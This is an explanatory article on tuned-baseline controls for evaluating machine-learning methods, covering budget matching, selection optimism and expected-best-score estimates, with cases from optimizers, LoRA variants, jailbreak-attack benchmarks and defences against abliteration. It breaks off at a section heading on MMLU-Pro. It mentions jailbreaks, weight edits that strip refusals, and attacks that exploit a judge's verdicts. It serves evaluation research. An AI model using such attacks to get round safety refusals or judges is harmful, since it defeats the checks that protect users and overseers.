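# Tuned-baseline controls: testing whether an evaluation method's gains are real

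## What is a tuned-baseline control?

A tuned-baseline control is a check on whether a new method really improves on an older one. The experimenter takes a simple, established alternative, gives it the same resources that went into the new method, and compares the two again. If the new method still wins, there is good reason to credit the idea behind it. If the gap closes, the extra resources probably produced most of the original gain. Machine-learning researchers have run such checks for about a decade on language models, image generators and training algorithms. The check can also be used on the automated tools that developers use to test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, where a new attack method, judge or auditing agent often beats a rival that nobody had tried to make strong.

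### The parts of an evaluation pipeline

An automated evaluation pipeline tests a model and scores the results with little human help. The model under test is the target. Another language model usually plays the attacker, which tries to get the target to do something it should refuse, or the auditor, which probes more widely for faults such as deception. The test items set the topic of each conversation. A judge (a model, a rule or a person) decides whether a response counts as a success. The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control logic that let a model work through many steps as an agent. A score for an agent therefore measures the harness and the model together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

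Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has all of these parts. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The user supplies seed instructions, each describing a scenario to explore. The auditor turns a seed into a conversation with the target, inventing tools and their outputs, and can roll the conversation back to try a different approach. A judge model then rates the transcript against a rubric. A later version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 seeds.

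Improving a pipeline means changing one of its parts so that the whole does its job better. An attacker is usually measured by its attack success rate, the share of attack goals that the judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. A judge might be measured by its agreement with human raters, and an auditor by the number of known faults it finds. Real upgrades tend to change several things at once. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and measures to stop targets from noticing that they are in a test. If an audit with the new version found more misconduct, either change could be the reason.

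### Why beating the default settings proves little

The inventor of a method spends weeks rewording prompts and trying out settings. The baseline often gets a single run at the settings its creators published, which they chose for other models and tasks. The two therefore differ in both the new idea and the tuning budget, meaning the resources used to choose settings before the final measurement. They often differ in run-time budget too, which is what the finished procedure may use on each test item, such as the number of attempts. The new method could score higher because the idea works, or because the tuning works and the idea does nothing.

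Running both methods at the same settings does not fix this, because different methods do best at different settings. LoRA fine-tunes a language model by freezing its original weights and training small added matrices, and many papers have proposed refinements of it. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested eight learning rates, which control the size of each training update. At the lowest rate, a refinement called LoRA-GA beat plain LoRA by more than 11 points on a set of school mathematics problems (64.06% to 52.82%). LoRA-GA starts training with gradients, the signals that drive each update, about 100 times larger, so it can learn at rates where plain LoRA barely improves. But across all eight rates, plain LoRA's best score was higher than that of most of the refinements.

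### An 18-point gain, taken apart

A headline figure can hide unequal test conditions. In an invented example, a new red-teaming method, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, has a reported attack success rate of 58%. The baseline reaches 40%, but with its default settings and fewer attempts per goal. A second team then breaks down the comparison using held-out items, which were not used to tune either method.

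| Step | New method | Baseline | Gap | Points explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first reported | 58% | 40% | 18 | |
| Run the method on fresh items | 55% | 40% | 15 | 3 (selection optimism) |
| Tune the baseline | 55% | 49% | 6 | 9 (tuning) |
| Allow equal attempts | 55% | 53% | 2 | 4 (attempts) |

Selection optimism is the amount by which a score overstates performance on fresh items because somebody picked it for being the highest. Here it inflates the method's score by 3 points but doesn't affect the baseline's, since nobody picked the baseline's default settings for their score on these items. Selection optimism can affect the sign of a gap as well as its size. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests whether common ways of reporting a tuned score get the sign of the tuned-versus-default difference right.

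The split of 9 points for tuning and 4 for extra attempts depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the second team had added the extra attempts first, raising the untuned baseline from 40% to 46%, and tuning had then raised it to the same 53%. Attempts would now account for 6 points and tuning for 7. This happens whenever the factors interact. A well-tuned attack often succeeds on the first try, so further tries add less. The total is 13 points in either order. Reporting both orders, or their average (8 for tuning and 5 for attempts), is more honest than presenting one split as a fact about the method.

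The last 2 points are unexplained. They may come from the new idea, from chance, or from some advantage that the second team did not match, such as feedback from the judge between attempts.

### Where the practice comes from

In 2015, Levy and colleagues reported that rival techniques for turning words into vectors performed about equally under similar settings, as *Evaluating Word Embedding Hyper-Parameters for Similarity and Analogy Tasks* (2018) recounts. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom used a large automatic search to tune the leading language-model designs of the day. These were the LSTM, the old standard from 1997, and two challengers: the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design that a computer search had found. They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower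 is better.

On a standard news corpus, with models of 24 to 28 million parameters, the published figures were 69.0 for the LSTM, 65.4 for the highway network and 64.0 for NAS. After the search, with 24 million parameters each, they were 58.3, 62.2 and 59.7. The LSTM improved by more than 10 points and moved from last to first, while the highway network improved by about 3. Melis and colleagues think the most likely reason for the difference is that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it more, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". The check took a lot of computation, since the tuner needed about 1,500 trials to find its best settings for one LSTM.

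Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. They tried 100 random settings of each of seven variants on each of four image collections. Most variants could reach similar scores with enough searching, and none was consistently best. The variants still differed, and one had clearly the best score on photographs of faces but the worst on handwritten digits. A "bad" variant with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget, and Lucic and colleagues concluded that a single best score means little unless the reader knows how much searching went into it.

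Neither result changed common practice much. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) reviewed 64 papers on refinements of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a single fixed learning rate. Only one had considered learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together. When they tuned plain LoRA and nine refinements themselves, the best results were within 1–2% of one another, whereas earlier papers had claimed gains of 10% or more. Other fields have the same problem. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers claiming that machine learning solved differential equations faster than conventional numerical methods. Of these, 60 understated how well the conventional methods perform.

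Sometimes nobody has run the baseline at the budget being compared. The first version of *When to Repair a Graph ANN Index* (2026), a paper on maintaining a search index, claimed a large advantage at a budget of one repair pass. It had baseline results only for zero and four passes, and estimated the result for one pass by linear interpolation. The estimate was 25% of the achievable improvement. Running the baseline with one pass produced 50.6%, which eliminated the claimed advantage.

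### Faster optimizers against a better-tuned AdamW

A recent case with unusually complete numbers involves optimizers, the rules that turn training data into changes in a model's weights. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. Researchers proposing replacements have typically claimed that their optimizers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these alternatives against AdamW in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*.

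They first tuned the baseline, AdamW, which several of the earlier papers had run with a training recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Changing only the peak learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of 100 million parameters, a speedup as large as those claimed for most of the proposed replacements.

Wen and colleagues then tuned all eleven optimizers by the same procedure. Starting near the settings in each optimizer's original paper, they varied one setting at a time over a grid and kept a change if it lowered the validation loss (the prediction error on text outside the training set) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change lowered the loss by that much. The full search took too much compute to repeat at every model size, so for larger models they searched only the settings whose best value changes with scale, and for the largest they predicted those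 values from a fitted formula.

Suppose a new optimizer reaches some loss after training on D tokens (word fragments), and AdamW's fitted learning curve shows that AdamW would need D′ tokens to reach the same loss. The speed-up is then D′/D. No alternative exceeded 1.4 against the tuned AdamW. Muon and SOAP, two of the strongest, managed about 1.3 on small models and 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the lower loss no longer came with better benchmark scores, as AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98.

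So most of the claimed advantage came from a weak baseline, but some of it was real. How much of it remains in large models is still in dispute, and the answer depends on how well the new optimizers are tuned. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tuned Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer on a small model and used theory to work out how the settings should change with size. All three then kept a speed-up of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speed-up at the largest size fell below 1.1. Poor tuning can therefore put the new method at a disadvantage as easily as the old one. Both studies found a maximum speed-up of about 1.4, well under the factor of two in many of the original claims.

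In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) found that Muon and SOAP also outperform AdamW on much larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, especially when each update uses a very large batch of text. Theirs was a different kind of comparison, because they carried learning rates over from one optimizer to another by matching the size of the weight updates, rather than searching separately for each. This saves compute, which is sensible at such a scale, but it leaves open how much a thorough search would have improved AdamW's results.

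### Better, as good, or undecided

A tuned-baseline control can support any of three conclusions, each of which needs its own evidence: the method is better, the tuned baseline is as good, or the study is inconclusive.

A method is shown to be better only if its advantage survives the matching and is too large to be due to chance. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate configurations each for Muon and AdamW on four small training tasks, then ran each optimizer's best configuration from five matched random starts. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs, which establishes its advantage only for those tasks and that budget. With equal training time, AdamW led on both language tasks because Muon's updates take longer to compute.

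Showing that the tuned baseline is as good requires more than failing to find a significant difference. Before seeing the data, the experimenter must set an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that would still be too small to matter. Equivalence tests then check whether the uncertainty around the measured difference fits inside that margin. The 1–2% spread that Lee and colleagues found among LoRA methods counts as equivalence only for readers who consider 2% negligible.

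If the uncertainty is too wide to support either claim, the result is inconclusive, though authors often report it as a tie. In the comparison by Akhtar and colleagues, AdamW finished the equal-time run on the larger language model 0.73% ahead, with an interval that just included zero, which establishes neither a lead nor a tie. The uncertainty is much greater in the invented red-teaming example. If each method had faced a separate set of 200 attack goals, the 95% interval around the remaining 2 points would run from about −8 to +12, so the new method could be much better or much worse than the tuned baseline. Narrowing that interval to one point either side would take about 19,000 goals per method, or somewhat fewer if both methods attacked the same ones.

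## What has to be matched, and how is a tuning budget counted?

A developer uses the tuning budget once, while the finished procedure uses its run-time budget on every test item, so the two can differ greatly in size. If a team tunes an attack by trying 100 configurations, each on 50 development goals with up to 20 attempts per goal, tuning can take up to 100,000 target calls (responses generated by the model under test). A final test on 200 goals with the same attempt limit takes at most 4,000.

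A study can match the run-time budget but not the tuning budget, or the reverse. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven published jailbreak attacks, which try to get a model to fulfil requests it should refuse, and allowed each attack at most 100 calls to the target model per request. That cap matches the run-time budget, but it leaves out the work each attack's inventors had put into choosing its prompts and settings, so the winner could simply be the best-tuned attack. The opposite mistake is to give two attacks 100 tuning trials each and then let one make 50 attempts per request and the other five. Attacks with the same cap can also make different numbers of calls, because an attack with eight fixed templates has nothing left to try after its eighth call.

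### What else can differ

Two attacks that each make 20 calls are not evenly matched if one uses every response to write its next prompt and the other sends 20 prompts written in advance. A baseline that doesn't use responses is still a reasonable comparison if using them is part of the new idea. But if an attack has access to verdicts from the judge that will also decide the final score, it can find responses that the judge wrongly counts as successes, so its baseline needs the same access. The baseline also needs the same development data, because a method tuned on 500 examples that resemble the test items has an advantage over one tuned on 50 that do not.

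The tuner, the procedure that picks which settings to try next, can also favour one side. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimizers, comes with baseline results, and its documentation warns that anyone who uses a different tuner has to recompute them. It also asks for equal computation when methods have different numbers of settings. This is harder on the method with more settings, because ten trials cover a single setting well, but a grid of three values for each of five settings needs 243 trials.

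The breadth of the search space also matters, because a wide range wastes trials on settings that never work and a narrow one may leave out the best. People usually know which ranges to search for a popular method because others have used it for years. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) point out that there is often no way to measure how much this experience has shaped a method's ranges, and they doubt that any simple rule can make a comparison fully fair. Hand-tuning leaves even less evidence of the effort behind it. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a variant of the Muon optimizer trained a model of 8 billion parameters to a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, with manually chosen settings for both. Without a trial count, a reader cannot tell whether both were tuned with equal care.

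A comparison can be valid even when the tuning budgets are unequal. Dodge and colleagues note that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more would not change the conclusion. The result is ambiguous only when the method with the larger budget wins. Comparing a lightly tuned new model with the LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned for some 1,500 trials is therefore informative only if the new model wins. Readers rarely have the information to apply this rule. Of 50 papers that Dodge and colleagues sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

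### What each unit hides

No unit captures every cost, and two methods with equal totals in one unit can be far apart in another.

| Unit | What it counts | What an equal total can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | Configurations tried during tuning | One trial may cost many times as much as another |
| Target calls | Responses from the model under test | Work done by attacker and judge models, and the length of each exchange |
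| Tokens | Text that the models read and write | A large model needs far more computation per token than a small one |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Limits on access to the target; for closed models, nobody outside knows the figure |
| Money | Total spending | Prices differ between providers and change over time |
| Machine hours | Time on a processor | Faster hardware and better-written code |
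| Human hours | Writing prompts, debugging, choosing ranges | Differences in skill, and work done before anyone kept a record |

Trials are the usual unit for tuning because they are easy to count. In an experiment on classifying film reviews, Dodge and colleagues gave 50 trials each to logistic regression, a simple statistical model, and to a convolutional neural network. Each trial took 1.56 seconds of training for logistic regression and 39 seconds for the network, so 50 trials took about 78 seconds for the first and more than half an hour for the second. In those 78 seconds, the network finished only two trials. Hours are also an imperfect unit here because the network ran on a graphics processor and logistic regression ran on an ordinary one. In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) recommend multiplying the number of trials by the average resources each one uses,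 measured, for instance, in FLOPs.

For attacks, the choice is often between counting target calls and counting FLOPs. He and colleagues prefer target calls because every attack on a closed model has to make them and anyone can count them. Providers also limit and monitor access, so calls may be what a real attacker runs out of first. A developer testing its own model has no such limit and may care more about money or hours. An attack can also make fewer target calls by using its own attacker model more, as the attack with the fewest target calls in their comparison did, so He and colleagues report attacker calls separately. FLOPs combine the work of attacker, target and judge into one number, but a reduction in one does not always allow more of another.

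The choice of unit can change which optimizer wins, but it doesn't always. Wen and colleagues mainly compared optimizers by training tokens, because earlier work had kept the extra time per step of designs such as Muon below 10%. In small-scale tests by Akhtar and colleagues, AdamW overtook Muon on language tasks when the two were compared by training time instead of data. It is safer to report results in at least two units and check whether the same optimizer wins in each.

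### The expected best score after n trials

Dodge and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the best score a smaller tuning budget would have given, using scores the experimenter already has. Their method applies to random search, in which every trial draws its settings independently from the same distribution.

Let V be the score of one trial. The best of n trials is at most v only if all n of them are at most v, and since the trials are independent,

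P(best of n ≤ v) = P(V ≤ v)ⁿ.

Nobody knows the true distribution of V, so Dodge and colleagues substitute the recorded one. Sort the N recorded scores from lowest to highest as v(1), v(2), …, v(N). The share of scores at or below v(i) is i/N (with no ties), so the estimated probability that the best of n trials is at most v(i) is (i/N)ⁿ. Subtracting the same quantity for the next score down leaves the probability that the best is exactly v(i). The expected best score is the sum of the scores weighted by these probabilities:

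E(n) = Σ v(i) × [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i−1)/N)ⁿ], for i from 1 to N.

Suppose five trials scored 40, 42, 45, 50 and 60.

| Score | Weight for n = 1 | Weight for n = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.200 | 0.008 |
| 42 | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| 45 | 0.200 | 0.152 |
| 50 | 0.200 | 0.296 |
| 60 | 0.200 | 0.488 |
| **Expected best** | **47.4** | **53.6** |

The expected best score is the average for one trial, but with three trials almost half the weight falls on the top score, 60. A conventional report would give only that top score. If a rival had scored 52 after a single trial, it would look worse, although it is probably ahead when both methods have a budget of one trial.

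Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is biased slightly downwards whenever n is more than 1 and the scores vary. The formula treats the n trials as draws with replacement from the recorded ones, so the 40 could be drawn three times. Their unbiased version averages the best score over every set of n different recorded trials, which gives v(i) the weight C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example there are ten sets of three. The best score is 45 in one of them, 50 in three and 60 in six, so the expected best is 55.5 rather than 53.6.

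The bias can change which method appears better. Tang and colleagues simulated the tuning of two text classifiers with 25 recorded trials each. For budgets of 20 to 25 trials, the original formula on average put the wrong classifier ahead. They also tested the bootstrap, a common way to get an error range by resampling the recorded scores. With 50 recorded trials and a budget of 20, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. The unbiased estimate is still uncertain. When n equals N, it is the highest recorded score, so it depends on one trial. Both estimates are more reliable when n is well below N.

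### Why a whole curve says more than one point

Plotting the expected best score against n gives a budget curve, and the curves of two methods can cross. In the film-review experiment, the neural network's best score after 50 trials was 40.5% and logistic regression's was 39.8%, so the network looks better if only the best scores are reported. But logistic regression had the higher expected score for budgets of up to about ten trials. Dodge and colleagues found two crossings when they compared three ways of representing words for another classifier, with budgets measured in hours. The representation that needed the least compute was best below about two hours, one that needed more was best between about six hours and a day, and the one that needed the most was best at ten days.

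Budget curves can also show how much tuning must have gone into a published score. The paper introducing SciTail, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reported that its new model beat three baselines. Dodge and colleagues tuned all four models by random search. The new model needed about 20 trials to match its published score in expectation, while a baseline that counts overlapping words needed two, probably because the baselines had originally received much less tuning. With a large budget, every model scored well above its published figure, and the best model depended on the budget.

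A curve estimated from a few trials may depend on luck. Lourie and colleagues took two samples of 25 trials for the pair of classifiers that Tang and colleagues had studied. In one sample, the more complex classifier overtook the simpler one, but in the other it never did. The choice between the biased and unbiased formulas made little difference by comparison.

Lourie and colleagues therefore draw a band around the whole curve. They compute upper and lower limits for P(V ≤ v) that hold at every score at once, with a chosen probability such as 80%. Raising these limits to the power n gives limits for the best of n trials. From the resulting curves they read off the median best score, which is the lowest score that the best trial has at least a one-half probability of not exceeding. In the five-trial example, four trials scored 50 or less and three scored below 50. The estimated median for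 three trials is therefore 50, because (4/5)³ is 0.512 and (3/5)³ is only 0.216. The median is more convenient than the average because its limits stay finite even when scores have no maximum.

They tried this on two versions of the language model DeBERTa, with 48 random trials for each. The 80% bands were far enough apart to give strong evidence that the newer version was better at every budget. They think requiring completely separate bands is stricter than necessary. They tentatively count the evidence as fair if each band excludes the other method's estimated curve, and as weak if only one does.

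### Rankings that depend on the budget

Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019) used such curves in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* to revisit a debate about two families of optimizers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies one learning rate to every weight in a network, while Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, adapts the step for each weight. Wilson and colleagues had earlier compared the best scores after tuning and found little reason to prefer Adam.

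Teja S and colleagues tested how quickly a random search finds good settings for each optimizer on nine tasks, including image recognition, text and regression. They tuned only the learning rate in one version of Adam and all four main settings in another. On the classification tasks, tuning the learning rate alone gave better average results for budgets of up to 16 trials. With more trials, tuning all four settings did better on three of those tasks. At small budgets, SGD did about 20% worse than Adam with only its learning rate tuned. At large budgets it did about 10% worse, though on two tasks it became the most likely winner late in the search. Averaged over all nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was best at every budget, but the winner on a particular task often depended on the budget, as did the size of the lead.

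Their explanation is that good settings for SGD occupy a small region and those for Adam a large one. A search that stops early will probably miss the small region, even if its best settings are as good as Adam's or better. Teja S and colleagues therefore define an optimizer as an update rule together with a probability distribution over its settings, and think inventors should publish both. Anyone comparing attacks or judges could use the same definition, replacing the distribution with a list of candidate prompts.

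Their budget does not include the preliminary search used to obtain the distributions. They searched wide ranges, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to those. They excluded this search on the grounds that others can reuse the distributions on new tasks. But the search used mostly the same tasks as the final comparison, so the small-budget results are probably better than a newcomer to those tasks would get.

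### Search spaces that decide the answer

Even when each method gets the same number of trials, the experimenter can influence the result through the choice of search ranges. Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed this by repeating one of Wilson and colleagues' experiments, in which several optimizers train an image classifier. When they searched over learning rates and left Adam's other settings at their defaults, as Wilson and colleagues had done, SGD was clearly more accurate. The difference practically disappeared when they also searched over Adam's ε.

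Adam divides each step by a running measure of recent gradient size plus ε, a normally tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The best settings in the search had very large values of ε. At those values, ε outweighs the gradient measure, so the divisor is nearly the same for every weight and Adam behaves much like SGD with momentum. In effect, the wider search space included both methods. Both searches are defensible, but they support different conclusions about whether SGD is better.

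A significance test does not protect against this. It measures the variation between repeated runs at the chosen settings, which in the first search was small compared with the gap. The uncertainty comes from a decision made before the runs began, and Cooper and colleagues argue that no probability distribution describes such decisions well.

Cooper and colleagues propose a stricter standard. It assumes an adversary who wants to mislead the reader and can freely choose search spaces and random seeds within a total computing time t. A procedure is "t-non-deceptive" if the adversary cannot reliably obtain whichever of two opposite conclusions they choose within that time. One way to meet the standard is to run K × R random trials, divide them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. Cooper and colleagues proved that this works if the permitted search distributions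 are similar enough and R is large enough. The required R grows with the square root of t, so an honest experimenter needs far less computation than the adversary, but it also grows exponentially with K unless the permitted distributions are identical.

In practice they used a looser version. After 200 random trials for each optimizer, they repeatedly drew small subsets and recorded which conclusion the majority supported. About 79% of the draws went against the claim that SGD beats Adam. That is enough to reject the claim if the required agreement is 75%, but at 80% the result is inconclusive. The procedure guarantees only consistency, so its conclusions can agree and still be wrong if every permitted search space leaves out a method's best settings.

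Equally careful teams can still disagree because their training settings differ. Wen and colleagues and Semenov and colleagues compared optimizers for language models at around the same time. Semenov and colleagues ranked two improved versions of Adam above Muon, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text behind each update. Their runs used at least 0.4 million tokens per batch, whereas the most thoroughly tuned runs by Semenov and colleagues used at most 0.1 million. Small batches make updates noisy, which suits optimizers designed to reduce noise. For larger models, Semenov and colleagues also carried over learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from smaller models, whereas Wen and colleagues found in their search that 0.004 to 0.008 worked better. The difference in batch size probably reflects the hardware,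 since Semenov and colleagues used up to eight graphics processors and Wen and colleagues used 128 specialised chips that small batches would have left partly idle.

### A hundred trials for each of five defences

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an AI safety study, shows what equal tuning looks like in current practice. It proposes a defence, INSEP, for models whose weights anyone can download. These models are open to abliteration, an attack that edits the weights so that the model stops refusing harmful requests. The main comparison tested INSEP against six published defences at their default settings. In an appendix, Brugere and colleagues then tuned INSEP and four of the others on one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Problems in training ruled out the other two, LAT and Booster.

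Each defence had a budget of 100 "instantiations", meaning copies of the model trained and tested with different settings. The same adaptive tuner chose the settings for all five defences. It used the results so far to decide what to try next, so the formula for the expected best score does not apply to these trials. The full evaluation was too demanding to run on every copy, so the tuner used a simpler score that averaged harm under two of the five attacks with measures of refusal on harmless requests, coherence, directness and general knowledge. Brugere and colleagues then ran the full evaluation on the top three copies of each defence.

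The final score, called the composite, runs from 0 to 1. It is high only if the model resists the attacks and still gives useful answers to ordinary requests.

| Defence | Default settings | Copy ranked first by the search | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.864 | 0.811 | 0.949 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| RR | 0.459 | 0.476 | 0.763 |
| AMRA | 0.416 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| ReFAT | 0.291 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

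INSEP comes first in every column, and even at its default settings it beats every tuned rival. ART drops from second with default settings to fourth when each defence is represented by the best of its three copies. INSEP's lead over the runner-up shrinks from 0.257 with default settings to 0.186 with the best copies, and to 0.068 with the copy that each defence's own search ranked first. The last figure is arguably the fairest, because choosing among three copies by their final scores uses the test results. But it is very uncertain, because each tuned score comes from a single training run, and AMRA's default score had a standard error of 0.197 across three runs.

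The tuner's reduced score, which covered only two attacks, explains some of the odd results. The best copy of RR was almost immune to four of the attacks but had a harm score of 0.824, on a scale from 0 to 1, under the simplest form of abliteration, which was not one of the two attacks used in tuning. INSEP's first-ranked copy had a milder form of the same weakness, with a harm score of 0.308, compared with 0.052 for the default version. All five searches used the same incomplete score, but it may have misled some more than others.

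The defences had equal trial budgets, but the comparison was unequal in other ways. The search covered eight settings for INSEP and four or five for each rival, and it included the learning rate only for RR. AMRA calculates its changes to the weights directly, without the gradual training that the other defences need, so its trials probably took less compute. A breakdown of INSEP's search covers 115 completed trials instead of 100. Brugere and colleagues had also compared several collections of training prompts for INSEP on a smaller model before the search began, and the trial count leaves out that work. For three of the rivals they had no published code, so they wrote their own versions from the papers. Most of these differences favour INSEP, though searching more settings with about the same number of trials may have held it back.

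## How much of a tuned score is luck?

Selection optimism arises because tuning favours configurations whose scores were raised by luck as well as by quality. Giving both methods the same tuning budget does not remove this optimism.

Suppose a team tries 20 configurations that are all equally good and measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score, and 3 points is about what 280 pass-or-fail items give when half of the attempts succeed. One of the 20 has to come first. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected value of the highest score is

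E(highest) = μ + σ × c(n),

where μ is the true quality, σ is the standard error, and c(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *The Implementation Lottery*, a study of automated research discussed below. For n = 20, c(n) is 1.87, so the best configuration will look 3 × 1.87 = 5.6 points better than it is.

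| Configurations tried | c(n) | Bias with a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.5 |

The bias grows slowly once the search is large. Going from 20 configurations to 100 adds about 2 points. Testing each configuration on four times as many items halves the bias.

In practice the bias is often smaller than this. When all the configurations are scored on the same items, an easy set raises every score together, which cannot help one configuration beat another. If the configurations' errors have a correlation of r, the bias shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces 5.6 points to 4.0. The bias also shrinks when the configurations differ in true quality. If true quality is also normally distributed, with standard deviation τ, a fraction τ²/(τ²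 + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average configuration is real. With τ and σ both at 3 points, the best of 20 configurations looks 7.9 points better than average, and about 4.0 of those points are real.

### Why tuning both methods does not cancel the bias

When a team tunes both methods on the test items, the two biases cancel only if they are the same size, which an equal number of trials does not guarantee. Suppose both methods get 20 trials and every configuration of both is equally good. One method's configurations differ widely and have independent errors, so its best score is 5.6 points too high. The other's are slight rewordings of a single prompt, with an error correlation of 0.9, so its best score is only 1.8 points too high. The first method then appears to lead by 3.8 points through luck alone.

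Luck distorts a comparison more when one system has more configurations to choose from than the other. In a simulation in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, every configuration of two systems had the same true accuracy of about 60%, and both systems answered the same 500 items. System B always had three configurations. When system A also had three, its best score was higher than B's in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. With ten configurations A won 76% of the time, and with 50 it won 94%. The bias in A's score rose from 1.5 points with three configurations to 4.0 with 50. The imbalance is most extreme when a tuned method is compared with an untuned default.

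Scoring both winners on fresh items removes the bias from both scores. The bias returns if the team tests several finalists on the fresh items and reports the best, because the team has then used those items for tuning.

### What a tuned score should estimate

A score on fresh items shows how good one particular configuration is. A tuned-baseline control is meant to compare methods, so it needs to know how well each method does when somebody tunes it with a given budget. With other development items, or another random seed, the same search might have returned a better or a worse configuration. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* therefore defines the target for a tuning budget B as

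θ(B) = E[μ(W, a(B, D))].

Here D is the set of development items, a(B, D) is the configuration the tuner returns after using them with budget B, and μ(W, a) is the expected score of configuration a on a new item W. The average is over the development items, the tuner's randomness and the new item. So θ(B) is how well the whole procedure of tuning with budget B and then deploying the result performs on fresh data.

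In an invented example, a search's winning configuration scored 61% during tuning and 55% on fresh items. The team repeats the whole search ten times, and the ten winners average 52% on fresh items. Someone who plans to use the first configuration should expect 55%, while a comparison of methods should use the 52% average. The tuning score of 61% is not a valid estimate for either purpose.

The budget curves of Dodge and colleagues need similar care, because a curve built from noisy development scores rises with the number of trials even when every configuration is equally good.

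The most direct way to estimate θ(B) is to repeat the search. In nested cross-validation, the experimenter divides the items into, say, five parts, runs the complete search on four of them and scores the result on the fifth. Doing this with each part held out in turn takes five complete searches, which is often more than a team can run.

### SIREN, step by step

SIREN is a cheaper procedure that needs only one search. It works as follows.

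1. Run the tuner with budget B and save a shortlist of its candidates. Freeze the shortlist, so that nobody can add to it or change it.
2. Take a pool of items that the tuner never used and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every candidate on the scoring half, and turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Score every candidate on the held-out half, and average these scores using the weights from step 3.
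5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Use a bootstrap to calculate an error range.

Each split uses an item either to choose the candidate or to compute the final score, never both. Over the ten splits, most items serve each purpose at least once, so little data is wasted.

The weights in step 3 come from the softmax function, which makes each candidate's weight proportional to exp(score/temperature). A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to the top candidate, and a high one spreads it more evenly. The result of step 4 is the expected score of a rule that picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities.

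The error range becomes unreliable if the top candidate is taken each time, although that would be more natural. When two candidates are close, changing a few items can switch which one is chosen, and the bootstrap misses that variation. In simulations with two candidates, 95% intervals based on the top candidate contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% with softmax weights.

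The bootstrap in step 6 works on items and never reruns the tuner. Each item affects the estimate through both the held-out scores and the weights, and SIREN adds these two effects into one number per item. It then multiplies that number's deviation from the average by a random draw from a normal distribution, adds up the products across items, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the interval. Each item keeps the same random multiplier for every system and budget, so intervals for differences account for all the systems being scored on the same items.

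In a simulation with 50 equally good candidates and 500 items, a conventional 95% interval around the best score contained the true value only 49% of the time, and whenever it missed, it was too high. SIREN's interval contained the true value 94% of the time.

### SIREN's results on MMLU-Pro

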